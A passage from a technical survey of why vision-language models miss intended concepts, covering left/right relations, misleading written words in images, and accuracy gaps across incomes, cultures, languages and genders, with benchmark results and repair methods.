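The vector $X_I$ is the average of $x_j\,p_j$ over the patches of image $I$, where $x_j$ is the horizontal position of patch $j$, increasing to the right, and $p_j$ is its embedding. The dot product of $X_I$ with a word's embedding $t$ is the average of $x_j\,(p_j\cdot t)$, which is low when the patches that resemble the word lie on the left. The score for "mug left of laptop" is $X_I\cdot(t_{\text{laptop}}-t_{\text{mug}})$.

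Take a picture with only four patches in a row.

| Horizontal position | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "mug" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to "laptop" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A plain average of the patches has a similarity of 0.225 to both "mug" and "laptop", and these similarities would be the same if the two objects changed places. Weighting the patches by position gives −0.019 for the mug and +0.019 for the laptop. The score is the laptop's value minus the mug's, which is +0.0375 before rounding, and it becomes −0.0375 if the objects change places. This method needs no training, and the words "left" and "right" only set the sign of the score, so their embeddings don't matter.

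The test used 118,287 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Each query named two kinds of object and a relation, and every wrong image contained the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. Text scoring ranked the right image above a reversed one 51% to 53% of the time, and the repaired score did so 81% to 96% of the time. When the right image had to beat 20 reversed ones at once, the repaired score ranked it first in 37% to 75% of searches, compared with about 5% for text scoring, which is chance. Results for above and below were slightly lower. The test suits the repaired score because the labels came from the centres of the objects' boxes, which that score also estimates.

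The repair doubles or triples the storage for each image and needs the patch features, which a service that returns only the final embedding doesn't supply. It also needs the query split into two objects and a relation. A simple parser managed this for only 37% of freely worded left/right queries, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. A system that lists candidate concepts could avoid much of this loss by having the proposer write relations in that form from the start. For a few hundred photographs, an object detector is probably simpler. One that compared the centres of its boxes matched the patch scorer on What's Up (both 99%) and scored slightly higher on VSR (77.5% against 76.3%), but it takes about a quarter of a second per image.

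Retraining is the usual alternative. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP-style models from scratch, varying the share of captions with a true spatial relation from none to all. Text scoring on left and right averaged 0.50 and showed no trend as that share rose. Even in the models trained only on relational captions, the embeddings of "left" and "right" had a cosine of 0.987, perhaps because the two words occur in nearly identical contexts. Training on each image and its mirror image in the same batch, with the relation word reversed in the mirror image's caption, didn't help either. The 24 models saw 373,528 different images, about a thousandth of CLIP's training set, and the runs with mirror images used only 65,536 image-caption pairs, so broader data might still close the gap. But the results make it doubtful that more captions mentioning left and right would be enough. In 2023 Hoehing,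 Rushe and Ventresque got a modest gain, from 0.49 to about 0.57, by fine-tuning on synthetic scenes paired with their left/right swaps.

### Scoring rules that cannot tell direction

Patch features don't guarantee success, because the rule that combines them can itself erase direction. The theorems of Li and colleagues identify rules that do so whatever the features are. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the strength of the match between patch $i$ and word $j$. Let $A_{ii'}$ be some relation between two patches, such as their distance, and $B_{jj'}$ a relation between two words, such as "is the subject of". A scorer that compares the layout of the image with the structure of the caption computes

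$$\operatorname{tr}(\pi^{\top}A\,\pi B).$$

1. A scorer that uses only the matches between patches and words, without $A$ and $B$, depends only on which words occur. It therefore gives a caption and its noun-swapped version the same score.
2. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when two entries exchange roles, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. Writing $A=A^s+A^a$ and $B=B^s+B^a$, the mixed terms cancel and the score becomes $\operatorname{tr}(\pi^{\top}A^s\pi B^s)+\operatorname{tr}(\pi^{\top}A^a\pi B^a)$.
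3. Reversing "left of" changes the sign of $B^a$ only. If $A$ is a distance, $A^a$ is zero, so the reversal has no effect on the score.
4. Swapping the nouns also changes $\pi$, but only by exchanging two of its columns. The same exchange in $B^s$ cancels this, and the two captions tie again.

The proofs assume that the text encoder processes each word separately, so they don't cover CLIP's ordinary score. For that score, Li and colleagues concede that they can't tell from their measurements whether pooling lost the direction or the text embeddings pointed the wrong way. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests address this question.

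To break the tie, Li and colleagues let $A_{ii'}$ be the signed distance from one patch to the other along the axis of the relation. The score then reduces to

$$2\mu_s\mu_o\; e\cdot(c_s-c_o),$$

where $c_s$ and $c_o$ are the average positions of the patches that match the subject and the object, $\mu_s$ and $\mu_o$ are the total strengths of those matches, and $e$ points in the direction that the caption names. Their scorer uses only the difference in positions, which makes it a close relative of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's repair. It raised CLIP from 49.6% to 90.5% on the ARO items without any training. On What's Up it reached only 31.6% with CLIP's features but 74.3% with SigLIP-2's. In a check on the full set of 412 photographs, it put the two objects in the wrong relative positions 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP-2.

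The scorer's margin is a useful measure of confidence. On the four two-choice test sets, the scorer was right on 99.8% of the items in the top 30% by margin. A system could accept those judgments and ask the person about some of the rest.

Some of VSR's annotators took "left" from the viewer's side and others from the object's own, and a chair that faces the camera has its own left on the viewer's right. Li and colleagues' scorer agreed with the annotators on 93% of true statements made from the viewer's side, but on only 22% of those made from the object's side. Someone who labels photographs with "bag to the left of the chair" in mind could mean either, and the two meanings coincide whenever the chair faces away from the camera. Both belong on the candidate list, but the patch scorers test for only the viewer's version.

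### Testing with the wrong picture

A model can also pick the right caption only because it is the more plausible sentence. Li and colleagues measure this by pairing each caption with an unrelated image from the same benchmark and scoring it again. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the captions or from general knowledge. They call the drop from normal accuracy to accuracy with unrelated images the grounded gain.

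Their most striking case involves verbs, in pairs of captions that swap who does something and who it is done to. The table compares these pairs with the left/right items. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.6 are generative models, so their figures come from the probability each assigns to the captions.

| Test | Model | Right image | Unrelated image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | CLIP | 72.7% | 41.3% | 31.4 |
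| | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.3% | 88.5% | 4.8 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 94.0% | 88.4% | 5.6 |
| Left or right | CLIP | 49.6% | 49.7% | −0.1 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 65.8% | 49.4% | 16.4 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 74.8% | 49.3% | 25.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 scores far higher than CLIP on the verbs, but its accuracy barely depends on the image. Comparing raw gains is a little unfair to LLaVA-1.5, which already scores 88.5% with the wrong image and so can gain at most 11.5 points from the right one. But the right image also closed less of its gap to a perfect score, about 41% compared with about 53% for CLIP. The left/right items are harder to guess without the right image, presumably because mugs, for example, are no more often to the left of laptops than to the right. Above and below are easier, and LLaVA-1.5 chose the right vertical relation 84% of the time even with unrelated images.

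A scorer that prefers plausible phrases can mislead when the intended concept is unusual. It tends to reject "table on top of a chair" even for photographs that show it, which makes the labels seem to contradict the concept. A developer can check for this by scoring each candidate and its reverse, such as "chair on top of a table", on unrelated pictures. If one scores much higher than the other, the scores depend on the wording.

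### Left and right in generative models

Generative vision-language models usually pass many patch features to a language model, so they aren't limited by pooling the image into one vector. Recent ones handle left and right far better than text scoring does. When Li and colleagues had models answer in text, LLaVA-1.5 was right on 65.7% of the ARO items, Qwen3-VL-8B on 87.9%, and Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026, on 89.7%. Qwen3.6 was also right on 99.4% of the four-way What's Up items and 88.0% of the VSR items. The readout matters here too, since Qwen3.6 scored only 74.8% on the same ARO items when Li and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the captions instead of having it answer in text.

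The vision encoder in a vision-language model tags each image patch with a code for its row and column, and the language model then assigns its own positions to the image features. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored only the column codes in the vision encoder, leaving the pixels unchanged. Three models then gave the same answer as they gave to a truly mirrored image on 84% to 93% of the left/right questions in CV-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions, compared with 6% to 20% without the change. Mirroring the positions inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers that followed the geometry.

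Because there are only two possible answers, some of these changes are just the result of disrupting the model. Shifting the column codes by half the picture's width also flipped about 80% of the answers. To separate disruption from the effect of direction, Enhao Cui and colleagues shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept it, so part of the effect does depend on the objects' order. Removing the column codes lowered left/right accuracy to 48–50%, about chance, and changed up/down accuracy by at most 5.6 points. The language model may still contribute weakly.

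Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route, with five open models. They trained linear probes to tell the left, middle and right objects apart from the vision encoder's output features, and the probes were almost perfect on new images. The same probes marked out vertical strips of the background in line with the objects, so the information about the layout is spread well beyond the objects themselves. The language model also builds an ordering of the objects, but this matters mainly when the encoder's version is degraded. When they amplified the encoder's spatial signal across all the patches, they corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on natural photographs. That figure is the best case, and it doesn't account for right answers that the amplification might spoil.

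Small models are still unreliable. On the CV-Bench questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right 73% of the time and answered "left" to 71% of them, although "left" was correct for only 48%. Qwen3-VL-4B was right 93% of the time. In most of the remaining errors that Enhao Cui and colleagues analysed, the model named the same relation whichever of the two objects the question was about. Such a model may register that one object is to the left of the other without recording which one. None of the three studies tested a closed frontier model, so these results cover only open models of up to 27 billion parameters.

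### Choosing a repair

A low text score can come from any of these faults, and the same encoder can have different faults on different pictures. The largest SigLIP-2 model was near chance by text scoring on both the What's Up photographs and the pasted scenes. A probe recovered the relation from the reversed part of its embedding 94% of the time on the photographs, while a probe recovered the direction only 46% of the time on the pasted scenes. Retraining the text side could conceivably help with the photographs, but it can't help with the pasted scenes because the pooled embedding no longer holds the direction.

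A developer can start by mirroring one of the person's positive photographs and scoring both versions with the phrase and with its opposite. This needs only embeddings, so it works through a commercial interface. If swapping the phrase doesn't change which version scores higher, text scoring isn't using the relation. A probe trained on other labelled pictures then shows whether the stored embeddings are worth keeping. If the probe succeeds on new objects, a trained linear scorer can replace the phrase, provided that both places are occupied in every picture, as in the pasted scenes. If it fails, the developer has to return to the images and use patch positions, a detector or a generative model. A developer with access to the patches can skip these tests, because scoring by position works whether or not the probe succeeds.

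The choice affects how often the intended concept stays on the list. Suppose the system keeps any candidate that contradicts at most three of 20 labels, as it kept "bright scene" for the desks. Text scoring is at chance, so it would keep "mug left of laptop" only about once in 780 tries. Li and colleagues' patch scorer, using CLIP's features, was right on 74% of the VSR items. That is well above chance, but if its errors are independent, it would still keep the correct concept only about one time in five. At the 88% that Qwen3.6 reached on the same items, the system would keep it about four times in five.

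## Whether written words are confused with the things they name

Dual encoders, which represent pairings and positions poorly, are also influenced too strongly by writing in images. CLIP learned from internet pictures, many of which presumably contain words that their captions repeat, so its image encoder learned to read as well as to recognise objects. A photograph of a clock next to the word "taxi" matches both "clock" and "taxi", and many models score "taxi" higher. This is the clearest documented case of an entangled concept, and researchers have traced it to particular parts of the network.

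### From a handwritten label to a thousand photographs

Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could change how CLIP classified it. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) recount in *QuISE* that Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked this behaviour in 2022 to the image encoder mixing written and visual concepts. Materzyńska and colleagues learned a matrix that projects the embeddings to separate the two, but they didn't identify which parts of the encoder process written words.

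*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it by hand. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour. Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%.

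Almost all of the 99 dual encoders did worse when the word was visible, by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows some of them, along with four of the twelve generative models.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, 336-pixel images | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP design, largest size, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP, base size | 99.2% | 81.4% |
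| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the word on the note for about two thirds of the photographs, so it would have done better by guessing.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. One encoder design scored 69.0% after training on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, and 69.2% after training on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. The choice of data mattered more, since the same design scored between 68% and 92% depending on the training set. A model trained only on the pairs in one data pool that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71%, compared with 89% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool. The filter probably favours pictures that display their own captions, which would pass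 CLIP's weakness on to the new model.

The LLaVA models all use the encoder in the table's first row. The largest of them was still right 85% of the time, so the encoder's patch features must represent the clock clearly enough for a good language model to name it. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA a more robust encoder and saw no clear gain in robustness.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have since been superseded, but small open models still have the problem. Lu and colleagues tested two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about 600 pictures. The models answered 89% of the questions correctly when the pictures were clean and 57% when they contained misleading words.

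### The attention heads that read

In these image encoders, the pooled embedding comes from a class token, an extra slot that the network processes together with the image patches. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and each head gives every patch a weight. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of these heads copy most of the information about written words.

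They took pictures from a 100-class version of ImageNet and printed the name of a different class on each one. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% in every model they tested.

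To find the heads responsible, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no text and printed words along the bottom edge. For each head they measured the share of its attention to the patches that went to the words. If $A_t$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$, the share for one picture is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t}{\sum_{t}A_t}.$$

Most heads gave that part of the picture no extra attention, but a few, all in the second half of the network, gave it a much higher share than the rest did. The word probe began to succeed only after the layers that contained these heads.

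A head can attend to writing without passing the information on, so Hufe and colleagues also changed where the suspect heads attended. Moving their attention from the patches to the class token reduced the printed words' effect on the classification, and moving it towards the patches increased that effect. One of these heads, in the sixth layer of the smallest model, also attended strongly to some unaltered ImageNet pictures, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices.

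The printed word never matched the object in its picture, so the word probe couldn't have succeeded by recognising the object. The pooled embedding therefore holds the word in a form that a linear classifier can read separately, and the word doesn't erase the object. The confusion arises at least partly in text scoring, because the phrase "taxi" lies close to both pictures of taxis and pictures of the word. So by the stricter definitions used for the happy faces and signs, the visual concept is partly unreachable as well as mixed with the written one.

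### One entry where the person needs two

Guessing what a person meant can require telling a written word apart from the thing it names. In HappyFaces, a test set from the company Aligned AI, the labelled photographs show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across the picture, and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". The person who labelled them may have meant the expression, as someone studying emotions would, or the word, as someone extracting text from images would.

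A learner also receives unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". It must produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, and its score is their average accuracy. If all four combinations are equally common and both classifiers rely on the word, the word classifier is always right and the expression classifier is right half the time. Their average is 75%, so only a higher score shows that the learner has separated the expression from the word.

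If the proposer works from a pooled embedding like CLIP's, a smile and the written word "happy" both move the embedding towards "happy", as in the example with the signs. The labelled groups then differ along a single direction, and the best phrase for that direction is "happy", so the candidate list has one entry where the person needs two. The person recognises "happy" as what they meant and accepts it, whether they meant the smile or the written word.

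The unlabelled pictures don't necessarily help. If the smile and the word have about equal influence, the embedding of a smiling person with "SAD" written across them lands midway between the two groups, and so does that of someone with a neutral expression and no writing. To list "smiling" and "the word HAPPY appears" as separate candidates, the proposer has to represent what moved the embedding as well as how far it moved. A generative model that works from patch features is better able to do this, but a CLIP scorer would then judge both candidates and could mix them up again.

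### Switching off the reading heads

Hufe and colleagues built a repair, Dyslexify, on their finding about the heads.

1. Rank all the heads by the share of their attention that goes to text.
2. Starting from the top, switch off one head's contribution to the class token and measure accuracy on pictures with and without misleading words.
3. Keep the head switched off if accuracy on the pictures with words improves. Otherwise restore it and go on to the next.
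4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a percentage point or more, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

The procedure does not retrain the model. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and never more than about 10% in any model. Accuracy on the pictures with misleading words rose by up to 22.06 points, from 46.70% to 68.76%, while accuracy on the ordinary version of the same set fell by less than one point. The repair is only partial, since the model with the largest gain still scored about 14 points lower on pictures with misleading words than on ordinary ones.

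Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads without any labelled images. They train a separate small network on each head's output to break it down into many patterns, each of which is active for only a few pictures. For each pattern $c$ they collect the $N$ pictures that activate it most and compute

$$\text{clarity}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(z_i,z_j),$$

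where $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding of picture $i$. A pattern for mallards collects pictures of mallards, which resemble one another, so its clarity is high. A pattern for writing collects book covers, product labels and watermarked photographs, which have little in common except text, so its clarity is low. In each of the late layers, Liu and colleagues select the heads whose average clarity is unusually low and redirect all their attention from the patches to the class token. A second measure, text attribution, selects heads according to how strongly patches with added text activate their patterns.

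Clarity scores can be distorted by the same confusion they are meant to detect. When Liu and colleagues printed the same few words across the pictures used for scoring, CLIP placed pictures with the same word close together, so patterns for writing looked coherent. In one model, the agreement between the clarity ranking and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17. The agreement recovered when they computed the similarities with DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text.

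Defense-Prefix, an older repair that Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, learns a token that goes before each class name in the text and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared the three repairs on five sizes of CLIP, using four test sets. Three are small collections of pictures with misleading words. The fourth consists of ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and the like. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

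| Repair | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for one model on Disentangling. That set has fewer than 200 photographs but accounts for most of the new method's advantage. Hufe and colleagues, using more data, reported scores for Dyslexify that are within about two and a half points of the new method's on RTA-100 and slightly better on PAINT. Liu and colleagues say performance on ordinary images falls by at most 1%, but the clarity version lowered the largest model's score by 3.3 points. They reduced this loss to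 0.4 points by muting a head only when its output is unusually strong for the picture.

The choice of heads matters. Muting the same number of late heads at random lowered accuracy on pictures with misleading words in three of the five models, and raised it by at most 7.9 points on average in the other two.

These repairs help generative models less. Dyslexify changes only the class token, so writing can still reach a language model through the patches. Liu and colleagues muted text-reading heads in the encoders of three generative models. Accuracy rose by about one point for Gemma 3 and modestly for Qwen3-VL, but didn't improve for InternVL3.5.

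### What the repairs take away

Repairing a model so that written words mislead it less can also make it worse at reading, which matters if a person labels photographs of shops and the intended concept is "has a sale sign". Hufe and colleagues tested their repaired models by showing them a picture of a word and having them pick that word from a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. They recommend the repaired models only where misleading text is a greater danger than poorer reading.

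If the proposer works from the repaired embedding, it is unlikely to suggest "has a sale sign". A generative proposer that reads the patches could still suggest it, but the repaired scorer would often misjudge which shops have such a sign, so the system would drop the concept from the list. The repair stops writing from interfering with concepts like "looks happy", but it also makes the system likely to miss what a person meant when the concept consists of writing.

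Better selection of heads probably won't avoid this trade-off. Liu and colleagues repeated their text-attribution scoring with scrambled characters instead of words and got almost the same ranking of heads in their smallest model (rank correlation 0.98). The heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything, so muting them blocks useful signs as well as misleading notes. Muting a head only when it is unusually active spares pictures without text, but a shop window with a large sale sign is the kind of picture that triggers the muting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up legitimate reading and leave measuring that loss to future work.

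A repair can also remove a concept unrelated to writing. Most words are unreadable in a mirror, so one way to isolate text is to compare a picture's embedding with that of its mirror image. MirrorCLIP does this and, according to Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, discards the part that differs as a by-product of printed text. But that part also encodes left and right. Without it, a desk and its mirror image have the same embedding, so the repair would make "mug left of laptop" absent rather than just unreachable, even in tidy photographs. Other concepts that differ from their mirror images, such as an arrow pointing right or a left-hand glove, would presumably be lost too.

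### Keeping both meanings on the list

A system that guesses what a person meant could use Defense-Prefix for some candidates and not others. It could score "clock" with the prefix and "has a sale sign" without it, because the prefix changes only the text embedding and the stored image embeddings still contain the writing. Nobody has reported a test of this combination. Training the prefix also requires labelled images, and in Hufe and colleagues' comparison the prefix lowered accuracy on pictures of aircraft by 3.4 points.

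Editing the picture also works. Hufe and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and blurred the writing that a text detector found in each picture. This beat Dyslexify at all five model sizes. In the model with Dyslexify's largest gain, blurring reached 79.6%, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify and 83.2% on pictures without added words. The detector has to run on every picture, but the original picture remains available. On HappyFaces, a system could judge "smiling" from the blurred copy and "the word HAPPY appears" from the text detector's output. These two candidates would disagree about a smiling person labelled "SAD", so the system needs to show the user that picture. Blurring could hide part of the mouth where the writing crosses it.

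Lu and colleagues replace the misleading words instead of blurring them. In their tests, changing how the words looked, for example with another font or a rotation, raised the two small models' accuracy only from 57% to 65%. Changing or removing the words' meaning raised it to 87%. Their method, QuISE, makes two copies of the picture and replaces the writing that might affect the answer with different, unrelated words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture, so the model can still answer questions about the writing itself, such as "What does the sign say?". Across four generative models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that misleading words had caused and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong.

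This safeguard could fail for the questions that a scorer has to answer. If the question is "Does this shop have a sale sign?" and unrelated words replace "SALE" in both copies, the model will probably answer "no" twice, and the wrong answer will be accepted because the two agree. For a yes/no candidate, a developer would do better to score the original and an edited copy separately, and ask the person whether the writing counts if the scores differ.

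## Which places and groups have concepts that the models miss

Models are more likely to lack the intended concept for some people than for others, depending on who took the photograph or wrote the instruction. They recognise everyday objects less often in poor homes than in rich ones, and they struggle to name things that few English captions mention. Their representations of some occupations are mixed with gender. By default, language models also give opinions that resemble those of some countries much more than others. Some other faults affect everyone, such as a scorer being misled by a sticky note that reads "taxi".

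### A bar of soap from Nepal

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income. A system counted as right if any of its top five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500, and 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled a bar of soap from a Nepalese home "food".

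DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to objects that look different and to unfamiliar settings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists what differs for each kind of object. Nappies in poor and rich homes differ most in colour, shape and texture, while kitchen sinks differ most in shape, pose and background.

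Newer encoders still have a gap in accuracy between income groups. *SigLIP 2* (2025) measures this gap as the largest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups. For one size of model, overall accuracy rose from 52.1% with the older SigLIP to 55.2% with SigLIP 2, but the gap only fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points. The largest SigLIP 2 model reached 57.2% with a gap of 28.3 points. *STAMP* (2026) found that better architectures raise accuracy for every income group, but more for richer homes.

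A gap in accuracy can produce a much larger gap in how often the right concept reaches the candidate list. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues trained a SigLIP model on English captions only. It correctly named 29.9% of the objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in homes with about $2,000 or more. Suppose two people each label ten photographs that show a stove and ten that don't, and the scorer is always right about the negatives but recognises 62.4% of one person's stoves and 29.9% of the other's. If the system allows the usual three contradicted labels out of 20, and errors are independent, it keeps "stove" 44% of the time for the first person and 1% of the time for the second. A real scorer would do better for both, because a yes/no question is easier than choosing among many names. But the scorer would tend to make the same error on all ten photographs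 of a single stove, which makes things worse for a person whose stove looks unusual.

### Things that few captions name

Some concepts have no common English name. DeVries and colleagues mention clothing styles, cultural events and household items. Others have a name that appears in few captions, and a dual encoder can learn a phrase only from pictures that people have captioned with it. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept occurs in the training data of CLIP-type models with how well the models later recognise it from its name alone. Across 16 comparisons, the relationship was roughly

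$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of training examples that contain the concept. Raising a dish from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore adds $b$ to the accuracy, and adding $b$ again takes another 9,000 examples. The relationship also held when the researchers controlled for how similar the test images were to the training images, and when they used entirely synthetic training data.

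Generative models show a similar pattern, although there is less evidence for it. In *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025), GPT-4 and Gemini detected 79–82% of products that are common online, such as AirPods, but only 30–32% of specialised equipment with fewer than 500 images online. The equipment may be harder to identify for other reasons, such as a less distinctive shape, and the test used only 100 images of it.

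A model can know something about a concept that is rare in captions. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, built a benchmark of 1,090 culture-specific concepts from 14 regions, about 40% of them food and drink. They excluded individual landmarks and people to keep to concepts with many examples, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. They also removed pictures that showed the concept's name. Each model first had to describe the concept from its name, then name it from a picture when asked questions like "What is this instrument called?"

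| Model | Describing it from the name | Naming it from a picture |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion parameters | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 60.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 77.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 82.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 |

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, but the trend across model sizes gives little reason to expect that size alone will close the gap. On tests scored out of 100, the larger Qwen3-VL model scored 21 points higher than the smaller one on descriptions, but fewer than two points higher on pictures. A model's ability to describe a concept was also only weakly related to its ability to recognise it, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.37.

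A proposer has to name what a person's labelled photographs show. If they show nadaswarams, many proposers will suggest "oboe" or "wooden instrument", although they could describe a nadaswaram correctly if someone typed the word. A scorer has the easier task of judging whether a picture fits a name already on the list. The benchmark tests naming but not this judgment, so its scores are better evidence about proposers than about scorers.

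*Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tested seven models on heritage sites in the Philippines. The models' geographic knowledge was weaker when they had to infer it from pictures than from text, and they had more trouble telling similar sites apart than recognising roughly what a site was.

Models also differ in which countries they answer questions about most accurately. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday culture, average accuracy was 65.97% for the United Kingdom and 43.79% for Ethiopia. But the Chinese model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 95.26% on picture questions about China and 67.38% on those about Algeria, while two American models did slightly better on the United States than on China. So a developer can't assume that the gap always favours the West, or that a model that works well for one country will work well for another.

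Developers can teach a model one missing concept at a time. Nikandrou and colleagues tested eight ways of doing this, including ordinary fine-tuning, on concepts each model had failed to recognise. Nearly all of them corrected the answer for the picture used in the edit, but with every method, the edited models scored only 7% to 28% on related questions, such as what the object looks like or where people use it. Edits also interfered with one another. Average performance had dropped sharply after 50 edits in a row, and after 250, fine-tuning the last layer left both Qwen models scoring close to zero. Editing may be practical for a handful of concepts, but teaching a model a whole region's dishes and instruments would need another approach.

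### Captions in Swahili

A person may also name the concept correctly in a language that the text encoder handles badly. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested two multilingual dual encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, on matching 1,000 pictures with captions in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* MetaCLIP-2 found the right caption for 78.1% of the pictures in six widely used languages, but only 44.1% in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. SigLIP-2 scored 63.3% and 21.7%.

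To locate the problem, the researchers replaced the text encoder's internal state at the final position of the Swahili caption, three layers before the end, with the state from the English translation. Accuracy for Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, about the same as for English captions. With the state from an unrelated English caption, accuracy fell far below 22.1%. So the last layers and the image embeddings work, and the problem is earlier in the text encoder. This test alone can't show that the encoder had understood the Swahili caption, because the replacement brings in the meaning of the English one. Retraining only the first three or four layers of the text encoder raised accuracy in the five languages by 9.6 points for MetaCLIP-2 and 17.1 for SigLIP-2, which is better evidence that the images weren't the problem.

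When someone types a Swahili phrase, the model has the concept but can't match the phrase to it. The system can translate the phrase into English before scoring it, but this works only if English has a word for the concept, and English lacks words for some of the concepts that matter here.

Generative models have a similar weakness. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports results from CVQA, a 2024 benchmark covering 30 countries and 31 languages. The models did worse on questions in the local language than in English, even when the questions were about the local culture. Language seems to matter less for text questions. In one setting of *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geographical questions translated into 17 languages, every model's accuracy differed by at most 2.1 points between its best and worst languages. In the other settings, the difference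 reached 9.0 points for one model.

### Lawyers and women

When a model links a role to a demographic trait, it has the concept of the role but doesn't apply it equally to everyone. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP recognises male and female legal secretaries about equally well, but male lawyers much better than female ones. Across occupations, the bias grows with the share of men in the workforce.

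*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises several studies. In one, CLIP associated "knowledgeable" with men and "feminine" with women. In another, Wolfe and colleagues compared 43 CLIP models with people's first impressions of faces. The models associated some faces with traits that aren't visible, such as trustworthiness. They learned an impression more strongly when the human raters agreed on it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, inherited these impressions.

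Suppose a person labels photographs of ten lawyers and ten other people, and two of the lawyers are women. In the worst case, the scorer for "lawyer" recognises all the male lawyers and neither of the women. It contradicts only two of the 20 labels, so "lawyer" stays on the list, and the person chooses it because it is exactly what they meant. If the system then searches the photographs of a firm where half of the lawyers are women, it misses half of the lawyers. The person gets no warning because the labelled photographs included so few female lawyers, and the same can happen with any group that is rare among the examples.

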